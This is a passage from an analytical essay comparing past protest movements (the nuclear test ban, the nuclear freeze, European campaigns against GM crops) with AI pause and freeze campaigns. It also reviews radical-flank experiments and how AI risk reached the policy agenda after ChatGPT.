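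Castle Bravo fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and it made nuclear testing an international issue within weeks. But Eisenhower's government considered a moratorium that spring and rejected it. In 1956 Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, proposed an end to hydrogen bomb tests and lost heavily. The accident forced officials to discuss testing but did not give them enough reason to stop it.

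The mass campaign grew in 1957 and 1958, when Americans founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) and Britons founded the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. The chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Campaigners concentrated on strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, which passed from grass to cows and into the milk that children drank. Parents could object to this contamination even if they had no opinion on nuclear strategy.

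Scientists with official access changed the debate over whether a nuclear test ban could be verified. Until late 1957 Eisenhower heard mostly from opponents of a ban, including the physicist Edward Teller, who argued that the Soviet Union could cheat. After Sputnik, Eisenhower brought a wider group of scientists into the White House. In the spring of 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that monitoring could work reasonably well, and that summer Western and Soviet experts meeting in Geneva agreed on the outline of a detection system. In August Eisenhower offered to suspend testing and negotiate.

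The Soviet Union had announced a halt to testing in March, and Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried that America looked worse to the rest of the world. So the campaign helped give the United States a motive to suspend its tests, while the scientists weakened the main technical objection. But neither could make the suspension last, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The United States followed two weeks later.

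The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, eight years after Castle Bravo, made both governments more eager for an agreement, and they reached one the following July. The crisis is probably the main reason for the timing, but it does not explain why they agreed about testing in particular. In August 1962, Britain and the United States had already proposed a draft treaty banning tests in the air, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, for which the two sides could not agree on inspections. This was a policy window in Kingdon's sense, because a proposal already existed when the political will emerged.

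Some people also contributed to more than one of these influences. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped to found SANE, carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in the months after the crisis. He then helped to organise public support for the treaty, which the Senate approved in September 1963 by 80 votes to 19. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave Pauling, SANE and a group called Women Strike for Peace the main credit for persuading the president, rather than arms control experts in government. His judgement is more valuable than a campaigner's would be, because insiders seldom have a motive to credit outsiders, but it is still one man's recollection.

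Campaigners wanted an end to all nuclear tests, but in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty they won only the part of their demand that dealt with fallout, which was what most of the public had feared. Testing moved underground, where the United States conducted more tests than it had before the treaty, and public interest faded.

### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the defence analyst Randall Forsberg published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carried them. Earlier campaigns had often opposed a single weapon, which drew them into technical arguments and meant asking only one side for concessions. According to *Freeze AI!*, an excerpt in The Nation from a book that urges a similar campaign on AI, Forsberg expected a simple demand on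 both countries to attract overwhelming support.

In November 1980, local activists put a nuclear weapons freeze on the ballot in three districts of western Massachusetts. It won 59 per cent of the vote, in places that also chose Ronald Reagan for president. On 12 June 1982, an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York, then the largest protest in American history. Ten states held referendums on a freeze that autumn, and only Arizona's voters rejected it. Together with local ballots, these referendums covered about a third of the American electorate.

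The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The 1983 resolution had no legal force, and amendments had loosened it so far that members who disliked the freeze could vote for it. Later that May the House approved money for the MX, a new long-range missile, and in October the Senate rejected the freeze. The campaign had made its demand acceptable in Congress but had not stopped any weapons.

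Public concern about nuclear war peaked in December 1983, eighteen months after the largest rally. That month, 24 per cent of Americans named it as the country's most important problem, nearly four times as many as in July. The Nation attributes the rise mainly to *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that about 100 million people had watched days before the poll. A freeze activist contributed to the rise by running much of the film's publicity, without the television network's knowledge.

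Historians disagree about whether the nuclear freeze movement influenced Reagan. In *Freeze!*, Henry Maar concludes that antinuclear activism and public demand made the peace of the late 1980s possible, and Lawrence Wittner also gives the movement much of the credit. There is good evidence that the movement had the administration's attention. Reagan's communications director recalled that many of his colleagues saw the campaign as a grave threat to their defence policies. In April 1982 Reagan told protesters by radio that he was with them and that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In May he proposed talks on reducing long-range weapons.

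Other historians explain Reagan's turn to arms control differently. Paul Lettow argues that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons since long before the freeze campaign. Beth Fischer emphasises a series of alarms in the autumn of 1983, including a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations to attack. Many accounts give the largest role to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. The first treaty to eliminate a class of nuclear weapons was signed in December 1987, well after the marches had ended. By then Reagan had beaten Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, in 49 of the 50 states.

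The evidence is strongest that the freeze campaign made Reagan speak differently and offer talks sooner than he otherwise would have. Its effect on the treaties is much less certain, because Reagan's own beliefs and Gorbachev's arrival could explain them. The campaign may also have prompted a policy that worked against its aims. Frances FitzGerald argues that Reagan announced his missile defence plan, nicknamed Star Wars, in March 1983 partly to take the initiative back from the campaign. At the Reykjavík summit in 1986, he and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish their nuclear weapons, but failed because Reagan would not give up the plan.

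### Supermarkets and modified crops in Europe

European opponents of genetically modified crops won restrictions that have lasted for more than 25 years. Their campaign intensified in 1996, when the first shipments of modified American soybeans arrived. Months earlier, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating infected meat. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth asked why anyone should believe similar assurances about modified food.

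Supermarkets were the campaign's most effective target. Sainsbury's and Safeway had sold a cheap, clearly labelled purée made from genetically modified tomatoes since early 1996. It sold well, so shoppers were not firmly opposed to the technology. In 1998 the British frozen food chain Iceland removed modified ingredients from its own products and advertised the change. Press coverage became much more alarmed in February 1999, and within about three months Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and Tesco had followed Iceland, as had the British arms of the food manufacturers Unilever and Nestlé.

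Rachel Schurman and William Munro explain in *Fighting for the Future of Food* why this pressure worked. A few chains sold most of Britain's groceries, many of them under the chains' own names, and a worried customer could easily shop at a rival. Retailers gained almost nothing from modified soya, since its benefits went to farmers and seed companies. Once the chains decided to avoid it, they could require their suppliers to find unmodified ingredients. Campaigners therefore needed to persuade a handful of companies rather than millions of shoppers or a parliamentary majority.

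Governments acted at about the same time. The European Union approved no new modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004, and in June 1999 five member states said they would block approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing, which the EU adopted in 2003. By then, a government that approved a crop could expect protests from opponents and little support from supermarkets that had promised not to sell it. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the EU had delayed approvals unlawfully, but demand for modified food had already largely disappeared. A 2015 law allowed member states to ban cultivation even of approved crops, and more than half of them used it.

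The same companies sold the same crops in the United States, and Americans kept eating them. The comparison suggests that the technology itself did not determine the outcome, although Europe differed in several ways, including the beef scandal. The victory was also incomplete, because Europe still imports millions of tonnes of modified soybeans for animal feed, and meat from those animals needs no label. In December 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to relax the rules for many plants made with newer gene-editing techniques.

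Supermarkets gave in to campaigns against modified crops because doing so cost them little. Campaigners on AI have fewer such targets. People who use a chatbot choose it because it helps them, and a company that drops the best model may lose money to competitors that keep it. Governments that restrict AI may also fear giving other countries a military advantage, which European governments didn't have to worry about when they refused modified crops.

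### PauseAI, Stop AI and the argument about a mass movement

PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and has branches in several countries, including Britain and the United States. It wants an international halt to training the most powerful AI systems until people know how to build them safely. It forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI, a group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest.

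Their protests have been small. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI in the United States, suggested that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". In 2025 a handful of people in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike. One of them, Michael Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind in London. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that he had found a short PauseAI protest too easy to ignore and thought that only coming back every day would put pressure on a company. In March 2026 he organised a march past AI companies' offices in San Francisco. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

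Some publicity has come from violence and threats, which both PauseAI and Stop AI condemn. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 over a threat that the authorities linked to a member of Stop AI. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a man who had posted on PauseAI's public forum.

PauseAI's letters have had more visible success than its protests. In August 2025 it published a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise to be open about safety testing. The signatures don't show that the letter changed Google's practice, or that the signatories would vote for a pause.

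People who agree about the danger disagree about whether advocates should try to draw larger crowds. Anton Leicht argued that private expert advice had stopped working as it did in 2023, but he does not see a mass movement as the remedy. He expects such a movement to adopt crude or unworkable proposals and to discredit safety experts. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, fears that badly informed allies would outnumber everyone else, and cites the water use of data centres as an example of facts the two sides can't agree on.

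Supporters of public campaigns answer that insiders have already had their chance. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that organised constituencies will shape whatever Congress passes, and that it will leave out the concerns of safety advocates who stay out of politics. He would recruit people through their concerns about jobs, surveillance and children's safety, which he regards as symptoms of the same concentration of power. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, so a march about extinction alone will probably stay small.

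The Belgian experiment shows why this choice is difficult. Politicians responded to both the size of a protest and its unity, and a coalition that includes people angry about jobs, electricity bills and extinction can draw larger numbers but looks less united. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote a report on AI protest for the research group Social Change Lab, thinks climate groups managed the problem by sharing the aim of limiting warming while disagreeing about nearly everything else. She is unsure whether people worried about AI could agree on a similar aim. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, prefers the example of the campaign against the slave trade, which quickly won over the British public. But Parliament took twenty years to abolish the trade after campaigners formed their committee in 1787, which would be too slow if dangerous AI arrives within a few years.

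### Irreplaceable and the demand to freeze AI

A freeze on AI development is one answer to Rogers's question about a shared aim. The American group Irreplaceable launched in late August 2026. Its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and trade unions. The group sums up its programme as "a say" for ordinary people in how AI is used, "a stake" in the economy and "a slowdown" of systems that could threaten humanity.

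By October Irreplaceable was demanding a freeze outright. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners such as National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the Women's March. It says that experts called the nuclear freeze naive, that a million people filled Central Park, and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". It omits the five years between the rally and the first treaty, including the dangerous autumn of 1983.

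The walkout took place on 20 October in 50 American cities and college campuses. About two dozen people protested at OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) counted dozens at a state college north of New York City. Denver7 interviewed two organisers in Colorado for *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. One talked about cheating, the climate and jobs for programmers, and the other wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres. People with quite different complaints had united behind the word "freeze", much as they had behind Forsberg's, but they meant different things by it.

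At the beginning of December, Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all development of the most advanced AI. The campaign is modelled on the nuclear freeze and costs at least a million dollars. Irreplaceable's executive director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress, which moves slowly, time to write good laws. The group's *Our Plan* sets a slower timetable than the call for a halt suggests. Irreplaceable intends to build a base in 2026, assemble a coalition in 2027, question candidates in 2028, press a new president and Congress in 2029, and have binding rules in force by 1 January 2030.

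The plan is for federal legislation, and the comparison with the 1980s is weakest here because an American law cannot stop Chinese companies. Forsberg's freeze applied to the Soviet Union too, which answered the charge that it would give a rival the lead. Even so, it had critics. In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Rothman (2026) quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called it "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

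Irreplaceable also faces doubts about how much of its support is spontaneous. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, a hostile article on a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the group was paying campus organisers $2,000 a week, had not named its donors, and shared a strategist with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. Unions and parties routinely pay organisers, and doing so does not make a protest fake. But a politician who suspects that money produced a crowd will treat it as weaker evidence of how people will vote.

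Nobody has yet shown that any of these groups changed a rule on AI, and the timing weakens some of the claims they might make. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI, less than a week after Irreplaceable launched and almost seven weeks before its walkout on 20 October. In a poll that September, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The walkout can at most have added to concern and a proposal that already existed. Comparing places where it rained on the day of the walkout with places that stayed dry, as was done for the Tea Party, might detect local effects, but crowds of a few dozen would probably be too small.

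Aroneanu expects faster change than his group's timetable implies. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes him as saying that even supporters of unrestricted development recognise that their position is untenable, and that it will "break dramatically". He is in effect predicting a preference cascade. By then, some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI down, but Congress had not agreed on what a law should contain.

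## Whether extreme demands make moderate ones acceptable

Some advocates think that demands with little chance of passing can help milder ones pass. Suppose one group wants to ban the training of more powerful AI systems, while another wants a law that makes companies admit outside auditors. By this argument, the call for a ban makes the audit law look moderate, so legislators who would never vote for the ban are more likely to vote for the audit law.

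The outcome that matters is whether the audit law passes. The ban could become more respectable, or the group asking for audits more popular, without changing any votes on the law.

### Contrast, familiarity and bargaining

A simple model of one legislator shows how demanding a ban could help the audit law pass. On a scale of how strict AI rules are, having no new rules is 0, the audit law is 3 and the ban is 10. The legislator with the deciding vote prefers rules at 1 and votes for whichever option is closer. She votes against the audit law because it is 2 points from her ideal, while having no new rules is 1 point away. Adding a ban that cannot pass doesn't change either distance, so the demand has to change something else to win her vote.

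Demanding a ban could change how strict the audit law looks to a voter. If audits seem like a 1.5 in strictness beside a ban, they are only half a point from her ideal and she votes for them. This contrast effect should work only while she has the ban in mind.

Repetition could instead change what she wants. After years of hearing people discuss strict rules, she may find them less strange and come to prefer rules at 2.5. Familiarity takes longer to work than contrast, and it also makes the ban more acceptable.

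Bargaining changes what happens if she refuses. Suppose blocking the audit law leads to a ban with probability p, perhaps through a referendum. She ends up 9 points from her ideal if the ban passes and 1 point away if it doesn't, so her expected distance is 9p + (1 − p), or 1 + 8p. The audit law is 2 points from her ideal, so it becomes the better option for her once p is above one in eight. An advocate with no prospect of winning a ban can't use this threat.

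People also bargain by making concessions. In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues asked students to take young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. About 17 per cent agreed. Among students who had first refused to work as unpaid counsellors for two years, 50 per cent agreed. In a second experiment the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request. If legislators react similarly, a group that asks for audits gains no such advantage from another group's earlier demand for a ban.

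### Experiments on radical groups

Researchers have mostly studied a related question, the radical flank effect, which is how a movement's extreme wing raises or lowers support for its moderate wing. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term in 1984. According to Social Change Lab, Haines examined the funding of American civil rights organisations and concluded that the presence of radical groups had led white donors to give more to moderate ones. Cause and effect remain uncertain in funding records, since a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention.

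Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem by randomly varying what people read. In their first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to eating animals. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group. The other experiment used the same design with 1,656 people and climate groups. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over fifteen years or to end all fossil fuel use within one, and its members either held marches or damaged company property.

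In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics by one group raised support for another from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. In the climate experiment, support rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a hundred-point scale. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants also rated the second group's own methods as less radical when the first group used radical tactics, as a contrast effect would predict.

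One group's radical aim had no detectable effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. A peaceful group with a radical aim is the closest match to a law-abiding group that demands an AI ban. Support for the moderate group was slightly higher alongside a group of this kind than alongside one with moderate aims and tactics (5.12 against 4.90 in one experiment and 70.2 against 68.4 in the other), but differences this small could easily be due to chance. The radical aim did reduce support for the group that held it. In the animal rights experiment, that support fell from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused.

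Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, looked for the same effect in a real campaign. In November 2022 members of Just Stop Oil, a British group, spent a week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. The polling company YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people shortly before and shortly after the protests. Social Change Lab, which ran the study, reported that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. Support tended to increase most among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most.

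The protests can explain only part of even this small rise. Each extra point of awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would account for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in support. A United Nations climate summit took place during the same fortnight, and anyone who followed the news closely would have heard more about all kinds of climate groups. The researchers reply that if the summit explained the link, awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have been linked to support for climate policies, and they found no such link.

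The M25 study also tests tactics rather than aims, since Just Stop Oil was extreme mainly because it blocked roads. According to *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, the policies in the survey, including an end to new licences for oil and gas production, matched the demands of both groups.

### Why other experiments found a backlash

Two of the researchers behind the 2022 experiments had earlier measured how disruption affects support for the movements that use it. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. The movements included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Blocking highways or vandalising property lowered support for the movement in all six experiments and for its cause in five.

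The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a larger experiment on a representative sample of French citizens. Participants read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. Extreme actions also did not increase support for a more moderate climate group.

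Smaller studies have had mixed results. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes work by Nylund and colleagues in Australia and Britain, where extreme protest hurt the activists' own standing but not support for the wider movement. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found that radicals increased support for moderates in a British experiment but reduced support only for themselves in an American one.

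| Study | Participants | Support for the disruptive activists | Support for moderates | Support for the cause or its policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The activist's dilemma* | 3,399 | Fell | – | Fell in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | 2,772 | Fell | Rose | No change |
| Ostarek and colleagues | 1,415 | – | Rose with awareness of Just Stop Oil | No clear link |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 | Fell | No increase | Fell |
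| Nylund and colleagues | 689 | Fell | No fall | No fall |
| Dasch and colleagues | 940 | Fell in one of two experiments | Rose in one of two experiments | – |

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from comparing different columns of the table. Disruption can make activists unpopular and still help a moderate group that nobody blames for it. None of the studies in the table found that disruption raised support for policies overall. Support for climate policies did rise between the two M25 surveys, but the researchers attributed this largely to the climate summit. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* is more favourable. It reports a gain in policy support in Britain, but a drop in how far people identified as environmentalists. The researchers asked twelve colleagues which result mattered more. Six leaned towards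 policy support, one towards identity, and five would not choose.

The French experiment still contradicts the 2022 ones on support for moderates, and the reason is unclear. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that people are more likely to contrast two groups when they read about them within minutes. With more time between them, people may blend the groups, especially if opponents insist that the two are the same. Their climate experiment offered slight evidence of this. After they controlled for the moderate group's perceived popularity, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for that group was negative. AI companies that oppose audits have an obvious reason to describe everyone who wants rules as a supporter of a ban.

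### Experiments on extreme proposals

Evidence about proposals, as opposed to protesters, is scarcer but more favourable to the original claim. In six American survey experiments, adding an extreme policy to the options made the moderate policy on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it. The participants' own positions did not change. In the model, this corresponds to the audit law moving closer to the legislator while she stays put, which suggests that the effect comes from contrast rather than familiarity. However, the participants were ordinary respondents looking at a short list, without a lobbyist telling them that the moderate policy was the first step towards the extreme one.

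A demand may also change what the press discusses. In 2012 the American campaigner Bill McKibben began urging universities, churches and other institutions to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*, published by The Conversation, describes an analysis of 42,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015. As the divestment campaign spread, previously marginal ideas such as a carbon tax gained ground in the debate. Governments were also preparing for the Paris climate conference of December 2015, and this could have had the same effect. Other researchers told people in the United States, India and South Africa about divestment and found little sign that this increased support for climate policies.

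### The argument over demanding a pause in AI

In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Holly Elmore of PauseAI argues that most people judge what is acceptable by the culture around them. They remember being "more progressive than average" rather than what they believed, and apply that memory to today's standards. She recalls that almost none of the adults around her supported gay marriage in 2000, though few of them now remember objecting. In her view, this forgetting helps a new norm last because hardly anyone feels attached to the old one. It also makes people underestimate how far opinion can move, so she expects that a pause "will very likely feel impossible until it feels inevitable".

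Elmore wants an international treaty to pause AI for its own sake, not to make audits look mild by comparison, and she expects repetition to make the idea acceptable. As evidence, she cites how much changed in three years. AI safety experts in Berkeley had told her that a pause was nearly impossible and that talk of extinction was too weird for a mass movement. By 2026, the former senator Mitt Romney was calling extinction risk from AI the country's most urgent priority, and the White House had used export controls to cut off access to one of Anthropic's models, which Elmore counts as a partial pause.

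Experiments support her claim about memory. In 1973 the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman used group discussions to change high-school students' opinions about busing pupils to integrate schools. The students then remembered their earlier opinions as closer to the new ones than they had been. But forgetting an old view does not show what changed it. Other possible causes include AI systems becoming far more capable over the same three years and an open letter calling for a six-month pause, which had drawn wide attention before PauseAI existed in the United States. If memory is this unreliable, campaigners' recollections of what experts once told them are also weak evidence.

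Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, argued in 2024 that advocates rely too much on the idea that extreme demands always widen the Overton window, the range of policies considered acceptable. Officials have little time and judge proposals partly by whether the people making them seem credible. A drastic demand can therefore narrow that range by making its proponents, their allies and their other ideas look unreasonable. His main example was a 2023 article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted an international ban on large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres. Levin regularly heard people in Washington cite "bombing data centers" as a typical extreme idea. Sometimes the comparison seemed to make a milder proposal look reasonable, but some people used it as proof that nobody should listen to those worried about AI.

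Levin preferred small gains that reduce how much advocates must ask for next. For instance, President Biden's 2023 order required AI companies to report on their most powerful models, which gave one office the authority and experience to do more later. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so this gain was easier to reverse than Levin had hoped.

Supporters of bold demands reply that a position cannot become familiar if nobody states it. If every group asks only for what officials already accept, officials who privately want more will conclude that they are alone. One participant in the 2024 discussion had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings. None complained of radical ideas, but some disliked visitors who did not understand why a proposal was stuck. The evidence is modest, because officials who think a group absurd can decline to meet it. Another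 participant, with long experience in Washington, added that Congress now passes few bills and that these tend to be large, which leaves less room for small gains.

Levin welcomed public warnings about extinction from scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, and objected mainly to calls for particular governments or companies to take drastic action. He also allowed that a movement might do best with both kinds of group. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether advocates can describe an extreme danger without proposing an equally extreme remedy. Nate Soares implied that they cannot when he complained that California's SB 1047 was too timid.

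Simpson and colleagues found that a radical aim badly damages the group that holds it, as Levin feared, but they did not find that the damage spread to a moderate group alongside it. This favours leaving the call for a ban to a separate organisation. However, Cialdini's evidence suggests that a smaller request gains from a larger one only when the same person makes both, so separation would lose that benefit.

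### How to test the claim on legislators

These studies measured support for groups, identification with them, stated willingness to act, and opinions on policy, not how legislatures choose between proposals. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence shows that an extreme demand can reach Congress, but we can't tell from one bill what would have happened to milder demands without it.

A field experiment could come closer. Advocates of an audit bill would visit legislators in several American states, and researchers would randomly choose what each legislator heard beforehand.

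| What the legislator hears first | What it would help to test |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | The baseline |
| A different group demands a ban | Contrast |
| The audit group demands a ban, then retreats to audits | Concession |
| A different group describes the danger but demands nothing | Levin's distinction between warnings and demands |

Before and after the visits, researchers would ask legislators in confidence how strict the audit bill seemed, how strict they wanted the rules to be and how likely they thought a ban was. Contrast would change the first answer, familiarity the second and bargaining the third. The main outcome would be whether legislators co-sponsored the audit bill and voted for it. Testing familiarity would require repeated visits over several years. As in any such trial, legislators would also talk to one another.

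Randomising whole legislatures would keep members of the same legislature from talking across experimental groups, but it would leave too few cases. If an audit bill passed in 20 per cent of legislatures without a campaign for a ban and in 40 per cent with one, researchers would need about 80 legislatures in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The United States has only 50 state legislatures.

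## AI risk on the agenda from ChatGPT to the end of 2025

The events that brought AI risk to governments' attention after 2022 each happened once, and several came within weeks of one another. So the main evidence about which ones mattered is the order in which they happened.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It answered ordinary questions with fluent essays, letters and computer code, and anyone could try it for free. Officials could now see for themselves what AI could do, although OpenAI had not designed the release to persuade them of anything. In January 2023 US Representative Ted Lieu introduced a resolution on AI that ChatGPT had written. The first official restrictions dealt with everyday problems. New York City's schools blocked the program over cheating, and Italy's data protection authority kept it out of the country for most of April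 over privacy.

OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March. Later that month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk and two leading computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed it, but no laboratory paused.

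On 1 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It included no proposals for action, so company leaders could sign it without promising to change anything.

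On 16 May 2023, a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording of a computer-generated imitation of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) says that senators and witnesses discussed a new federal regulator, compulsory licences and audits, and that Altman himself urged Congress to regulate. R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, describes the mood as "fear-based".

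In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced an international summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". According to *Big bang, low bar*, officials had already discussed existential risk in the White House and 10 Downing Street.

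Official attention and public concern both jumped in 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts witnesses at congressional hearings on AI, and Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counts mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries. The American pollster Pew Research Center regularly asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited.

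| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at congressional AI hearings | 18 | 131 | – | 102 |
| Mentions of AI in 75 countries' legislative proceedings | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – |
| Americans more concerned than excited | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% |

These figures are better evidence about AI in general than about its dangers. Pollsters seldom asked about extinction before ChatGPT, so there is little to compare later polls with. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), for example, reports questions about existential threat that the researchers added to their survey only in 2023. Yearly totals also can't show whether ChatGPT or the open letters caused the rise.

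### The dispute over what moved Washington

People worried about AI had long worked behind closed doors with researchers, executives and policymakers, according to Transformer. When Ishual and Bagiński urged laboratory staff to speak out in 2025, the discussion turned to how private influence had fared in Washington. One side argued that a large shift in the Overton window after ChatGPT had displaced it, and that people should therefore speak honestly in public rather than save their credibility for private meetings.

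Another participant doubted that insiders had been swept aside, and pointed out that the shift began with a product whose abilities everyone could see. On this view, people in Washington changed their minds because of evidence, not because a few brave people said what they believed. The participant would have found the opposing case stronger if the two open letters had changed the conversation. Even then, officials might simply have learned from the letters that many experts were worried, without any preference cascade.

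The years before ChatGPT suggest that honest warnings alone are not enough to put AI risk on the policy agenda. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation. Congress heard only five witnesses on AI in 2017, and 18 in 2022. Both men were famous and spoke plainly, but senators could not yet try a product like ChatGPT for themselves.

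Britain's experience also makes it doubtful that ChatGPT was enough to put AI risk on the agenda. On 29 March 2023, four months after its release, the government published a policy paper on AI that proposed no new law and mentioned existential risk only in passing. On 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and they issued a joint statement that listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. Nobody released a clearly more capable model than GPT-4 in those eight weeks. But the pause letter drew worldwide coverage, Hinton left Google, and safety experts were meeting Sunak. Leicht considers those meetings decisive. GPT-4 came out only two weeks before the policy paper, so its effect may have been delayed. The extinction statement can't explain the 24 May meeting, because it came out six days later.

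It seems likely that ChatGPT made officials pay attention to AI, and that experts then influenced which dangers officials saw in it. Evidence from Sweden fits this account. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examined Swedish contributions to the debate after ChatGPT's release and concluded that academics, rather than politicians, were leading it.

Experts may have mainly informed officials in 2023 and emboldened them by late 2024. At the May 2023 hearing, Blumenthal read Altman's 2015 warning about extinction back to him and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, which suggests that the senator lacked information rather than courage. By late 2024, the elected official at Nate Soares's dinner already feared superintelligence more than the advocates around the table dared to say, which better fits an official who held a concern privately and needed encouragement to voice it.

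The extinction statement also gave politicians words they could quote without claiming expertise. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated it in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. Lord Fairfax of Cameron quoted it in the House of Lords in January 2026, in a speech that ControlAI had helped him prepare, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026).

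### From Bletchley to Paris

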